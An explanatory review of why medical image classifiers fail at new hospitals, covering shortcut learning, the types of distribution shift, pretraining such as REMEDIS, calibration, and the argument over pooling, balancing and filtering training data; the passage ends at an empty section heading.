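# Targeted data filtering and the robustness of medical imaging models to distribution shift

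## Why medical image models fail at new hospitals, and what filtering means

Medical image models are programs that take an X-ray, a scan or a microscope picture of tissue and estimate whether it shows a disease. They learn from training data, which consists of past images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Many of them become less accurate at a hospital whose images differ from the training data. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on a distribution shift. The problem is long-standing, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 82 studies, still describes frequent failures across hospitals, scanners and patient populations.

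The usual response to failure at a new hospital is to collect more data. Targeted filtering instead means removing training examples reasonably suspected of causing a particular failure, and training the model on the rest.

### How a shortcut forms

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured the problem on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network at Indiana University. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then scored each on new images by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing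 yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

| Training images | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both together | Indiana test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse at the other hospital than at their own. The pooled model's score of 0.931 is more surprising, because within either hospital that model performed almost the same as one trained on the hospital's own images.

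Because disease rates differed between the hospitals, a rule that uses only the hospital, and no medical information, can predict pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. Across the two collections, 91% of the images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the images without it came from the NIH. If we randomly pair an image with pneumonia and an image without it, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH in 73% of pairs. The rule ranks all of those pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time. Its expected score is therefore about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran such a rule on their test images, and it scored 0.861.

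A network can follow this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to do that, correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images. It relied partly on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. The network also separated inpatient from emergency X-rays within Mount Sinai without an error. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were archived with their colours inverted. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments, at 41.1% for inpatient X-rays and 32.8% for emergency ones.

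Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. To test whether disease rates drove the effect, Zech and colleagues assembled training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a 9.9% rate and the NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is clear, but the fall at Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641 is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals around its two scores overlap. Still, the visible differences between the hospitals did no evident harm until the pneumonia rates also differed, which made the hospital a predictor of the label.

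Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung and miss patients who have not yet been treated. Testing the model at a second hospital with the same treatment practices would not reveal this shortcut.

### The kinds of distribution shift

Let X be an image and Y its label. P(X) describes which images turn up and how often. P(Y) is the disease rate. P(Y|X) is the probability of the disease given the image, which a diagnostic model estimates. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) classifies shifts by their cause, and four of its types recur throughout work on filtering.

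| Shift | Medical example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Two laboratories stain the same tissue differently, or two hospitals own different scanners | P(X), because the same anatomy produces a different picture |
| Population | A model trained on young patients meets older ones | P(X), because the anatomy itself differs; P(Y\|X) stays the same |
| Prevalence | Pneumonia is on a third of one hospital's X-rays and a hundredth of another's | P(Y), while the look of diseased and healthy images stays the same |
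| Labelling | One hospital counts "possible pneumonia" as positive and another does not | P(Y\|X), even for identical images |

The table simplifies acquisition shift. P(Y|X) can change with how an image is acquired, though many researchers assume it stays the same across scanners. For example, a certain shade of purple may indicate tumour under one stain and ordinary tissue under another.

Prevalence shift changes the probability of disease given an image, because by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) equals P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X). If an X-ray's appearance is ten times as likely with pneumonia as without, the patient has pneumonia with probability 84% at Mount Sinai's rate and 11% at the NIH's. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines prevalence shift with P(Y|X) held fixed, which cannot be right if only the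 rate differs. The paper correctly warns, though, that adjusting a model's outputs for prevalence when the real change was in the scanner can leave its probabilities further from the truth.

Labels shift because most large collections use a program to extract them from radiologists' written reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared its program with the NIH's on the same 1,000 reports. At recognising that a report had ruled out an enlarged heart, the CheXpert program had an F1 score of 0.909 and the NIH program had 0.000. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The test reports followed the CheXpert team's own conventions, which favours its program, but a gap that large means that "no enlarged heart" can stand for different things in the two datasets. In the pneumonia study, Mount Sinai's labels counted a finding as present when the radiologist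 had only raised it as a possibility.

Real hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) finds all of Castro and colleagues' types relevant to its comparison of Duke and Emory universities. Emory's patients were younger, and 27 of its 103 cases were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in Duke's test set. Butler, Riley and colleagues write in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) that such mixtures are the norm in healthcare, and that the same statistical change can call for different remedies. In their hypothetical example, a model for predicting sepsis fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment is different. Giving some patients more weight does not help, and the measurements need to be recalibrated instead.

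Shortcuts also come from mixtures. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on images from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of younger men. When the model is used on older men scanned with ordinary machines, it may treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers often train an image model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it general visual features from a large collection of images, and fine-tuning then trains it further on data for the medical task. Zech and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a database of everyday photographs. Pretraining shortens the training needed for the medical task and can make a model less prone to memorising a small dataset. The pretraining collection may instead consist of medical images, and the images don't need labels. In self-supervised pretraining, a model learns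 from the images alone, for instance by matching two altered copies of the same picture.

Pretraining on photographs did not stop the pneumonia networks from using the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue. Zech and colleagues suspect that it may even have contributed, since fitting X-rays to such a network meant shrinking them to 224 by 224 pixels and losing fine signs of disease. We can infer little from their result about broader pretraining on medical images. For that kind of pretraining, it matters whether the new hospital's images could have occurred in the training data (an in-support shift) or include kinds that could not (an out-of-support shift).

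### Averages and the groups inside them

Average accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group of those images, where the images in a group share a label and another attribute. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses four groups: images with and without the disease at each of two hospitals.

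| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, disease | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |
| Hospital A, no disease | 3,000 | 2,700 | 90% |
| Hospital B, disease | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Hospital B, no disease | 4,900 | 4,851 | 99% |
| All images | 10,000 | 9,455 | 94.6% |

This model misses nearly every sick patient at hospital B, even though its average accuracy is almost 95%. The pattern is consistent with a shortcut in which the model predicts disease for patients at hospital A and health for patients at hospital B. Counterexamples are training images that contradict the shortcut, in this case those of healthy patients at A and sick patients at B. A model could learn from these images that the shortcut is unreliable, but they are inherently scarce.

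AUROC would not reveal the problem either. Hospital B supplies 100 of the 2,100 diseased images. If the model ranked those 100 below every healthy image but ranked the others perfectly, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.95. AUROC also measures only ranking and does not depend on the cut-off above which a hospital acts on a score, so a model can rank patients well within each hospital and still score all of Hospital B's sick patients below the cut-off.

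Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. Someone must know which attribute to group by, and the result varies widely with the cut-off and is often based on few images. Accuracy can be so low that a small gain may still leave a model far from usable. In Compton and colleagues' experiments, the median worst-group accuracy was 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart, both worse than a coin toss.

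### Filtering and its neighbours

Several other remedies also change what a model learns from its data. One is reweighting, which keeps every image but makes some count more than others. To correct for prevalence, each image with the disease gets a weight equal to the disease rate at the new hospital divided by the rate in the training data, and the other images are weighted by the same ratio for disease-free images. Moving from Mount Sinai's 34.2% to the NIH's 1.2% would give each pneumonia image a weight of 0.035 and each of the others a weight of 1.5. Filtering amounts to giving some images a weight of zero, so they cannot influence training.

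Balancing makes the groups or the disease rates equal across sources, usually by discarding images from whatever is over-represented. It overlaps with filtering, but it selects images to discard at random within a group. Augmentation keeps every image and adds altered copies, such as tissue images with their colours changed, so that the model learns to ignore those changes.

Adaptation changes the model or its inputs to suit a particular hospital, and normally needs some of that hospital's images. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) groups the options by what hospitals can share. Two hospitals can pool their images. If they cannot for privacy reasons, each can train locally and exchange only the resulting models, which is called federated learning. A hospital that has received a finished model can fine-tune it on local data. When developers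 cannot get any images from the new hospital, they have to make the model robust in advance, and this is where filtering is most useful.

Developers can filter data at four levels. The coarsest is the hospital, where they leave out an entire source. They can also remove some of a group, such as the healthy patients of one hospital. At the image level, they remove individual pictures, often using an attribution score, which estimates how much one training example raises or lowers performance on a chosen test example. The last level is the pretraining collection, which they filter before the model is trained on the medical task. Finer filtering discards less good data, but developers need to know more precisely which data is harmful.

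Deleting images at any level can itself cause a shift. Castro and colleagues explain that the type of shift depends on how the images are selected. Rejecting poor-quality images produces an acquisition shift, because the clinic will still produce them. Selecting by diagnosis produces a prevalence shift. Selecting by image and label together can create an association between them that did not exist in the patients. Filters for shortcut images generally use both, so they may remove one false association and introduce another.

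### The random-removal control

Filtering changes which images a model sees and also how many. To separate the two, an experimenter needs a third model beside the unfiltered and the filtered one: a model trained after deleting the same number of images at random. The change in accuracy then splits into two parts:

filtered − full = (filtered − random) + (random − full)

The first bracket is the effect of which images the filter chose, and the second is the effect of dataset size. Suppose a model reaches 80% accuracy when trained on the full dataset, 79% on the filtered one and 74% on the random one. Filtering lowered accuracy by one point overall, but the filter's choice of images added five points compared with a random choice. If the figures are 80%, 83% and 83%, filtering raised accuracy by three points, all of it from the change in size.

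Compton and colleagues found that adding training data from a second hospital can hurt a model's performance. To control for the amount of data, they randomly cut each two-hospital training set to the size of the one-hospital set, so any remaining difference in performance came from the mix of images.

If a filter outperforms plain random removal, the gain could come from its choice of individual images or from a change in the balance between groups. For example, a filter that deletes mostly healthy patients from one hospital also balances the data, which a simpler method could have done. A stricter control randomly deletes the same number of images from each group as the filter did. If the filter still does better, the gain comes from its choice of individual images.

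### The test beds

Four public collections of chest X-rays supply much of the evidence. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, and Compton and colleagues used 243,000 of its frontal images in their experiments. CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from 2002 to 2017. Its labels cover 14 observations and include an "uncertain" category. ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. PadChest has more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients at a hospital in Alicante, Spain, from 2009 to 2017. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) had physicians label 27% of the PadChest reports by hand and trained a network to label the rest.

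Compton and colleagues put the four on a common footing and found these rates:

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs (effusion) | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| No finding | 34.8% | 9.0% | 53.7% | 36.1% |

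A collapsed lung is thirty times as common in CheXpert as in PadChest. Pooling the two datasets creates the same kind of link between hospital and label that misled the pneumonia models. Some of the differences between the datasets reflect labelling as well as patients. Researchers can also use PadChest to test acquisition shift within one hospital, because it contains images from two makes of scanner and records which make produced each image.

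Camelyon17-WILDS tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, built it from 50 lymph-node slides from breast-cancer patients, ten from each of five hospitals. They cut the slides into small square patches, and the model predicts whether each patch contains tumour. Three hospitals provide 302,436 patches for training, a fourth provides 34,904 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training), and the fifth provides 85,054 for the final test. Only the fifth is an unseen hospital in the strict sense, meaning that it supplied no data for training, filtering or model selection. Koh and colleagues chose it because its patches looked the most distinctive.

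The baseline networks, which were not pretrained, reached 93.2% average accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. Moving one of the ten test slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the gap was not simply due to harder patches at the test hospital.

The failure in Camelyon17-WILDS has a different cause from the one in the pneumonia study. Koh and colleagues balanced the patches so that half contain tumour at every hospital, which means the hospital does not predict the label. The images differ between hospitals mainly in their stain. A filter that works by breaking a link between hospital and disease would therefore not help here, so filters that succeed on chest X-rays may not succeed on Camelyon17-WILDS, and vice versa.

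Results on this benchmark are also noisy. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. If a filtered model and its random-removal control each had ten runs with that much spread, a gap of less than about six points in average accuracy could easily be due to chance.

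## The case for more data and broader pretraining

Many developers would respond to a failing model by adding data and would see no reason to delete any. They would train on images from more hospitals and start from a network pretrained on a much larger collection.

More varied data should help because a network adopts any cue that reduces its errors on the training images. If all the images come from one hospital, nothing penalises a rule that works only with that hospital's scanner. If they come from many hospitals, and each supplies both sick and healthy patients, the rule fails on many of the images and training weakens it. The pneumonia study offers some support, since the model trained on two hospitals did better at Indiana than either single-hospital model, even though it had learned a shortcut.

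*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen et al., 2025) cites a study of 610,000 chest X-rays in which models trained jointly across five institutions outperformed single-site models on outside test data. In the paper's own review of six CT and MRI studies, AUROC fell by a median of about 0.03 on outside data, and models trained at several centres tended to lose less. Because there were only six studies, each of a different diagnostic task, the review cannot establish that the number of centres was the reason.

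More data can also mean unlabelled images, which can be used for pretraining. Many diagnoses depend on the same textures and shapes, so a network that has already learned them needs fewer labelled images for each new task. It also cannot learn a false link between a hospital and a disease during this pretraining, because the images have no labels.

Medical images are also slow to replace. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* that collecting 645 examples for predicting survival from colorectal cancer took over five years, and that a proper mammography dataset can take 20 years. On this view, a filter that deletes unusual-looking images wastes scarce data and may remove the variety that makes a model robust.

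### REMEDIS

The view took its current form in REMEDIS, a three-step training recipe that Azizi and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced in that paper.

The first is supervised pretraining on everyday photographs. The network starts with weights from Big Transfer, a method for pretraining on very large labelled collections, in this case JFT, which has about 300 million images.

The second is self-supervised pretraining on unlabelled medical images of the kind the task uses. For chest X-rays these came from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and for tissue they were 50 million patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection covering 32 cancer types. The method, SimCLR, is contrastive, which means that it learns by comparing images. It makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and the network turns every copy into a list of numbers.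 The loss for one copy is

loss = −log [ exp(s_partner / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ) ]

Here s_partner is the similarity between the copy and its partner, on a scale from −1 to 1. The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including the partner, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose a batch has two copies of each of two images, and τ is 0.1. If a copy's similarity is 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to each of the other two copies, the loss is 0.04. If all three similarities are 0.5, the loss is 1.10. Training to reduce the loss therefore pushes the network to give copies of the same image similar numbers and different images different ones, which teaches it to ignore whatever the alterations change.

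The third step is fine-tuning on labelled images from one clinical setting. Azizi and colleagues then tested the model in a second setting without further training. Their strong baseline had the same pretraining on photographs but not the second step, so the difference between the two models should come mainly from the unlabelled medical images.

| Task | Training setting → new setting | Baseline: training setting | Baseline: new setting | REMEDIS: training setting | REMEDIS: new setting |
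|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US telemedicine → Australian clinics | 0.923 | 0.755 | 0.926 | 0.763 |
| Diabetic macular edema (swelling in the retina) | Thailand → Australia | 0.891 | 0.718 | 0.902 | 0.731 |
| Chest X-ray findings | Stanford → NIH | 0.816 | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.798 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer → colorectal cancer, Graz | 0.916 | 0.791 | 0.954 | 0.876 |
| Colorectal cancer survival | Graz to 2007 → Graz from 2008 | 0.699 | 0.664 | 0.748 | 0.712 |
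| Breast cancer on mammograms | UK → Chicago | 0.869 | 0.711 | 0.870 | 0.725 |

The scores are AUROC, except for skin conditions, where they are the share of cases in which the model's top three diagnoses included the right one.

REMEDIS scored higher than the baseline in all six new settings. The largest gain, from 0.791 to 0.876, is the 10.7% relative improvement that Azizi and colleagues highlight. In four of the other five tasks the gain was 0.014 or less. REMEDIS also scored higher in the training settings, so its score often fell about as much as the baseline's when the setting changed. On chest X-rays the baseline lost 0.031 and REMEDIS lost 0.035. The loss shrank substantially only for cancer in lymph nodes, from 0.125 to 0.078. In most tasks, the extra pretraining made the model somewhat better everywhere without making it much less sensitive to a change of setting.

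The savings in labelled data are more impressive. When Azizi and colleagues trained REMEDIS further in the new setting, it matched the best baseline with between 1.4% and 33.2% of the labels, depending on the task. On chest X-rays it reached the lower end of clinicians' performance with 1,179 labelled NIH images, while the baseline needed 2,630. Azizi and colleagues estimate that needing fewer labels would save clinicians between 193 and 2,878 hours per task. A hospital benefits only if it can supply some labelled images of its own.

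### From REMEDIS to foundation models

*Robust and efficient medical imaging with self-supervision* (Azizi and Culp, 2023) announced the open release of REMEDIS models for chest X-rays and pathology. It called them foundation models, the usual term for networks pretrained broadly and then adapted to many tasks.

FOMO25, a 2025 competition for brain MRI models, tested the approach with very few labels (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*). Teams fine-tuned their pretrained models on 21 labelled cases from India to detect infarcts (tissue killed by a lack of blood), on 23 to outline a type of brain tumour, and on 200 from Boston to estimate age. The test scans came from Denmark. Of the 19 pretrained models, 16 ranked above a baseline trained only on the same labelled cases, and two ranked above a baseline trained on Danish scans. At detecting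 infarcts, the best pretrained model's AUROC was 0.21 higher than the first baseline's and 0.11 higher than the second's.

That is strong evidence for pretraining when labels are scarce, although Denmark was not strictly an unseen hospital system, because teams could try any number of versions on Danish validation scans before the final test.

FOMO25 gives less support to the idea that more pretraining data is always better. In one track, every team pretrained on the same 60,529 scans. In the other, teams could use any data, and generally used more. The restricted track had the higher best AUROC for infarcts (0.789, against 0.671 in the open track), but the open track had the lower best error in estimating age (6.8 years, against 11.0). The tracks also differed in their teams and network designs, so the data alone may not explain these gaps. Munk and colleagues found no reliable benefit from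 larger models or longer pretraining. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), however, reports that a larger pretraining dataset raised AUROC by 1.3%.

In *nnFoundation* (2026), partner institutions fine-tuned and tested a family of pretrained 3D radiology models on their own data, without sharing images with the developers. The pretrained models outperformed models trained from scratch, most clearly where data was scarce.

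*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) comes closer to testing models on an unseen hospital. It held out each of five chest X-ray datasets in turn and trained on the other four. Average AUROC on the held-out dataset was 0.510 without pretraining, 0.629 with ImageNet, 0.673 with DINOv3 (a self-supervised model of general images) and 0.765 with labelled X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The models were trained under a strict privacy method that limits what they can learn from any one patient. This makes training without pretraining unusually hard, so the gaps would probably be smaller in ordinary training. The ordering suggests that pretraining on images similar to the task's can help more than pretraining on a broader collection. On one held-out dataset, however, ImageNet pretraining scored slightly higher than MIMIC-CXR pretraining (0.674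 versus 0.662).

### Pretraining compared with other methods

Pretraining competes with many domain generalisation algorithms, which are training methods meant to make a model work in settings that supplied no training data. Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, compared 30 of them on three tasks: detecting tumour at Camelyon17's five hospitals, recognising dividing cells in five human and canine tumour types, and detecting tumour in four human cancers. For each task, they trained on all but one hospital or cancer type and tested on the one left out. They did nine runs for each pairing of an algorithm with a left-out hospital or cancer type, on both full and reduced datasets, for a total of 7,560 runs.

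Almost all the algorithms started from ImageNet weights, but the self-supervised entry started from a network pretrained on 19 million tissue patches from TCGA. Another entry, stain augmentation, separates an image into its dyes, randomly changes them and recombines them. The model then sees tissue in many colours, which artificially imitates the variety that more hospitals would supply. These two entries ranked first and second on average F1, while ordinary training ranked 17th.

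| Method | Camelyon17 | Dividing cells | Four cancers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| Ordinary training | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Most of the lead for self-supervised pretraining comes from the four-cancer task, whose images come from TCGA, the same collection used in pretraining. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the network had already seen the collection's range of variation, though not the same patches. Without that task, the lead over ordinary training shrinks from 5.1 points to 0.6, and stain augmentation scores highest. Pretraining on tissue helped more when labels were scarce. With 1% of the Camelyon17 patches, it scored 93.2 and ordinary training 85.8, but on the reduced set of dividing cells it scored 71.1 and ordinary training 72.6.

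Ordinary training averaged 95.6% accuracy at the held-out Camelyon17 hospitals, whereas Koh and colleagues' baseline reached 70.3% at the fifth hospital. The newer networks started from ImageNet weights and trained on four hospitals instead of three, and their average covers all five hospitals, not only the most distinctive one. Any of these differences could explain part of the improvement, but supporters of more data would recommend the first two.

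*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş et al., British Machine Vision Conference, 2025) compared eight self-supervised methods on 11 datasets of small, standardised medical images. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones improved accuracy on every dataset, by about 2% for pneumonia and up to 13% for retinal scans.

They also pooled three datasets of organs on CT scans, which produced better features than any of the three alone. Combining two of those datasets with chest X-rays and images of colon tissue did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, although the resulting model was better at recognising images unlike its training data. The gain from pooling the three CT datasets could come from size as well as variety, because the pooled dataset is larger than any of its parts.

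Bundele and colleagues measured transfer by freezing the pretrained network and training a new classifier on labelled images from the target dataset. This tests whether the features can be reused for another task, but not whether a finished diagnostic model would work at a new hospital.

### Discrimination and calibration between hospitals

AUROC measures discrimination, or how well a model ranks images. Calibration is how well its probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the images it gives a 70% probability of tumour will contain tumour. A model can succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose a model gives every tumour patch a probability of 0.9 and every healthy patch 0.8. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would report tumour in every patch.

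Expected calibration error (ECE) captures this failure. It sorts the predictions into bins by probability and compares each bin's average prediction with the share of its images that contain tumour:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |observed share − average prediction|

In the example, half of the patches are off by 0.1 and half by 0.8, so the ECE is 0.45. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.

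In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested eight foundation models: seven for pathology, and CLIP, a general model of images and text. Koyun kept each network frozen, trained a simple classifier on its features at one Camelyon17 hospital and tested it at another, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. With all 14,000 training patches, average AUROC at the new hospital (where 1 is a perfect ranking) ranged from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for Virchow2, which was pretrained on 3.1 million slides.

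More labels usually improved calibration too. As the training set grew from 140 patches to 14,000, ECE at the new hospital fell in 150 of the 160 combinations of model and hospital pair, and the average change was −0.149.

The opposite happened in a second set of tests, where the meaning of the label changed as well. In one, the classifier was trained to distinguish two kinds of colon polyp, then tested on detecting tumour in lymph nodes. AUROC in these tests was near 0.5, and ECE rose with more training labels in 28 of 32 combinations. Across both sets, more labels worsened calibration in 86–88% of combinations when AUROC in the new setting was below about 0.85, and in 1–8% when it was higher. Koyun presents this as an association, not as a general threshold. Among the hospital pairs, only CLIP's AUROC fell below 0.85. A plausible explanation is that more labels make a classifier's predictions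 more confident, which helps only if the rule it learned also works at the new hospital.

A high AUROC does not guarantee good calibration. On another lymph-node dataset, with 1% of the labels, the model with the best AUROC ranked seventh of eight for calibration, although the calibration rankings changed considerably when Koyun varied one setting of the classifier. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that foundation models still show scanner bias. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites evidence that rescanning the same slides leaves AUROC largely stable but shifts the predicted probabilities, so a fixed cut-off catches a different share of cases.

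Koyun's hospital tests cover only part of the problem that filtering addresses, because Camelyon17's data is balanced so that a model cannot use the hospital as a shortcut. The results are strong evidence that pretraining helps with differences in stain and scanner, but they provide little evidence about a case like the pneumonia study.

### The assumption that extra data does no harm

Azizi and colleagues write that, when appropriate and feasible, "all of the labeled and unlabeled data should be leveraged". This assumes that more images help a model or, at worst, do nothing. The experiments above mostly compare models with and without pretraining, or with more and less data. They do not test whether removing suspect images works better than removing images at random. A large collection can therefore improve a model overall even if some of its images make the model worse, and removing those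 images might improve it further.

More varied training data weakens a shortcut only if the added images contradict it. Adding images from a hospital with a very different disease rate can instead create a shortcut, and Compton and colleagues found that adding a second hospital sometimes reduced accuracy. Pretraining without labels does not rule this out, because the learned features can still encode which hospital an image came from, and fine-tuning can then link the hospital to the disease.

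## The case for choosing and balancing hospitals

Some researchers accept that varied data can help a model but doubt that the training set should include every available hospital. They think developers should decide hospital by hospital. Developers can exclude a hospital, or keep it and discard some of its images until the disease is equally common at every hospital. Either step requires only the hospital and label of each image, so developers don't need to know which image features reveal the hospital.

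### How pooling creates a shortcut

Suppose that two hospitals each supply 1,000 images.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Disease rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Hospital B | 50 | 950 | 5% |

Within either hospital, every image has the same source, so the source cannot help a model predict the disease. It can help when the two hospitals' images are pooled. The rule "diseased if from A" is right on A's 700 diseased images and B's 950 healthy ones, or 82.5% of the pool, whereas calling every image healthy is right on only 62.5%. The rule is wrong on the other 350 images, which come from diseased patients at B and healthy patients at A, and only these images penalise it during training.

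To balance the data, a developer can undersample B's healthy images until B has A's disease rate of 70%, which leaves about 21 of the 950. The rule is then right on 721 of the remaining 1,071 images, or 67%, which is worse than calling every image diseased (70%). Balancing removes the shortcut but discards 929 images, nearly half the pool.

Other kinds of balancing have other costs. Undersampling A's diseased images to B's rate of 5% would keep more images overall (1,316), but only 16 of A's 700 diseased ones. Reweighting keeps every image. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define joint balancing by giving each group the weight

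weight = P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

where Y is the label and Z is the attribute that should not predict it, here the hospital. Each of B's 50 diseased images then counts 7.5 times and each of A's 700 counts 0.54 times, so half of the total weight on diseased images rests on 50 patients.

### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues measured how often pooling does harm, using MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and PadChest. They trained models for nine labels: seven findings, "any of the seven" and "no finding". For each label, they used each dataset as the base hospital and added each of the other three, giving 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 comparisons. In each comparison, they trained one network on images from the base hospital and another on images from both hospitals, then tested both on new images from the two hospitals. They ran every configuration three times and recorded worst-group accuracy.

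This set-up favours pooling, because the added hospital is also one of the two test hospitals. Even so, adding it lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the comparisons (47 of 108). When the researchers controlled for the amount of data, the figure rose to 51%, so the extra images had evidently offset some of the harm.

In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose on the images where the shortcut gives the right answer and fell on the counterexamples, as would happen if the model had begun to use the hospital as a cue. Compton and colleagues also note that the worst group was among the counterexamples in 44 of the 47 declines. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons where pooling helped.

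A change in the overall disease rate could explain part of the decline. In the example above, adding hospital B to hospital A lowers the disease rate in training from 70% to 37.5%. Even a model that ignored which hospital a patient came from would then call fewer patients sick at both hospitals and miss more of those who are. But it would also do better on healthy patients at both, whereas the shortcut makes a model do worse on healthy patients at A. The 37 cases therefore suggest that the shortcut was usually involved, but they don't show how much of each decline it caused.

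For most diseases, the lower the added hospital's disease rate was relative to the base hospital's, the worse the change in performance. Predictions from a regression using only the disease and the ratio of the two rates had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. The disease also mattered, since adding a hospital almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart but seldom helped them detect pneumonia, even though the rates of both vary widely between the datasets. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model gains more from the hospital cue when detecting pneumonia because pneumonia is harder to see.

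A network can easily find the cue. When the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the internal features of their disease models, it identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for pairs of hospitals that the disease model had never seen. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. In another test, a network given only the central 8×8 pixels of each X-ray, about a thousandth of the image, distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy. It identified the exact dataset 73% of the time, against 25% by chance. Developers therefore can't remove the cue by cropping out text and metal markers. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect identification of the same four datasets from whole images.

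Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, show how badly a model can fail when the link between hospital and disease reverses. They built a training set in which 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. An ordinary network correctly classified 89% of new images with the same mixture, but only 37% when the researchers swapped the hospitals' roles, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They had shrunk the X-rays to 32×32 pixels, which removes many fine signs of disease and probably made the network rely more on differences between the hospitals than it would at full size.

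### Pooling in other kinds of data

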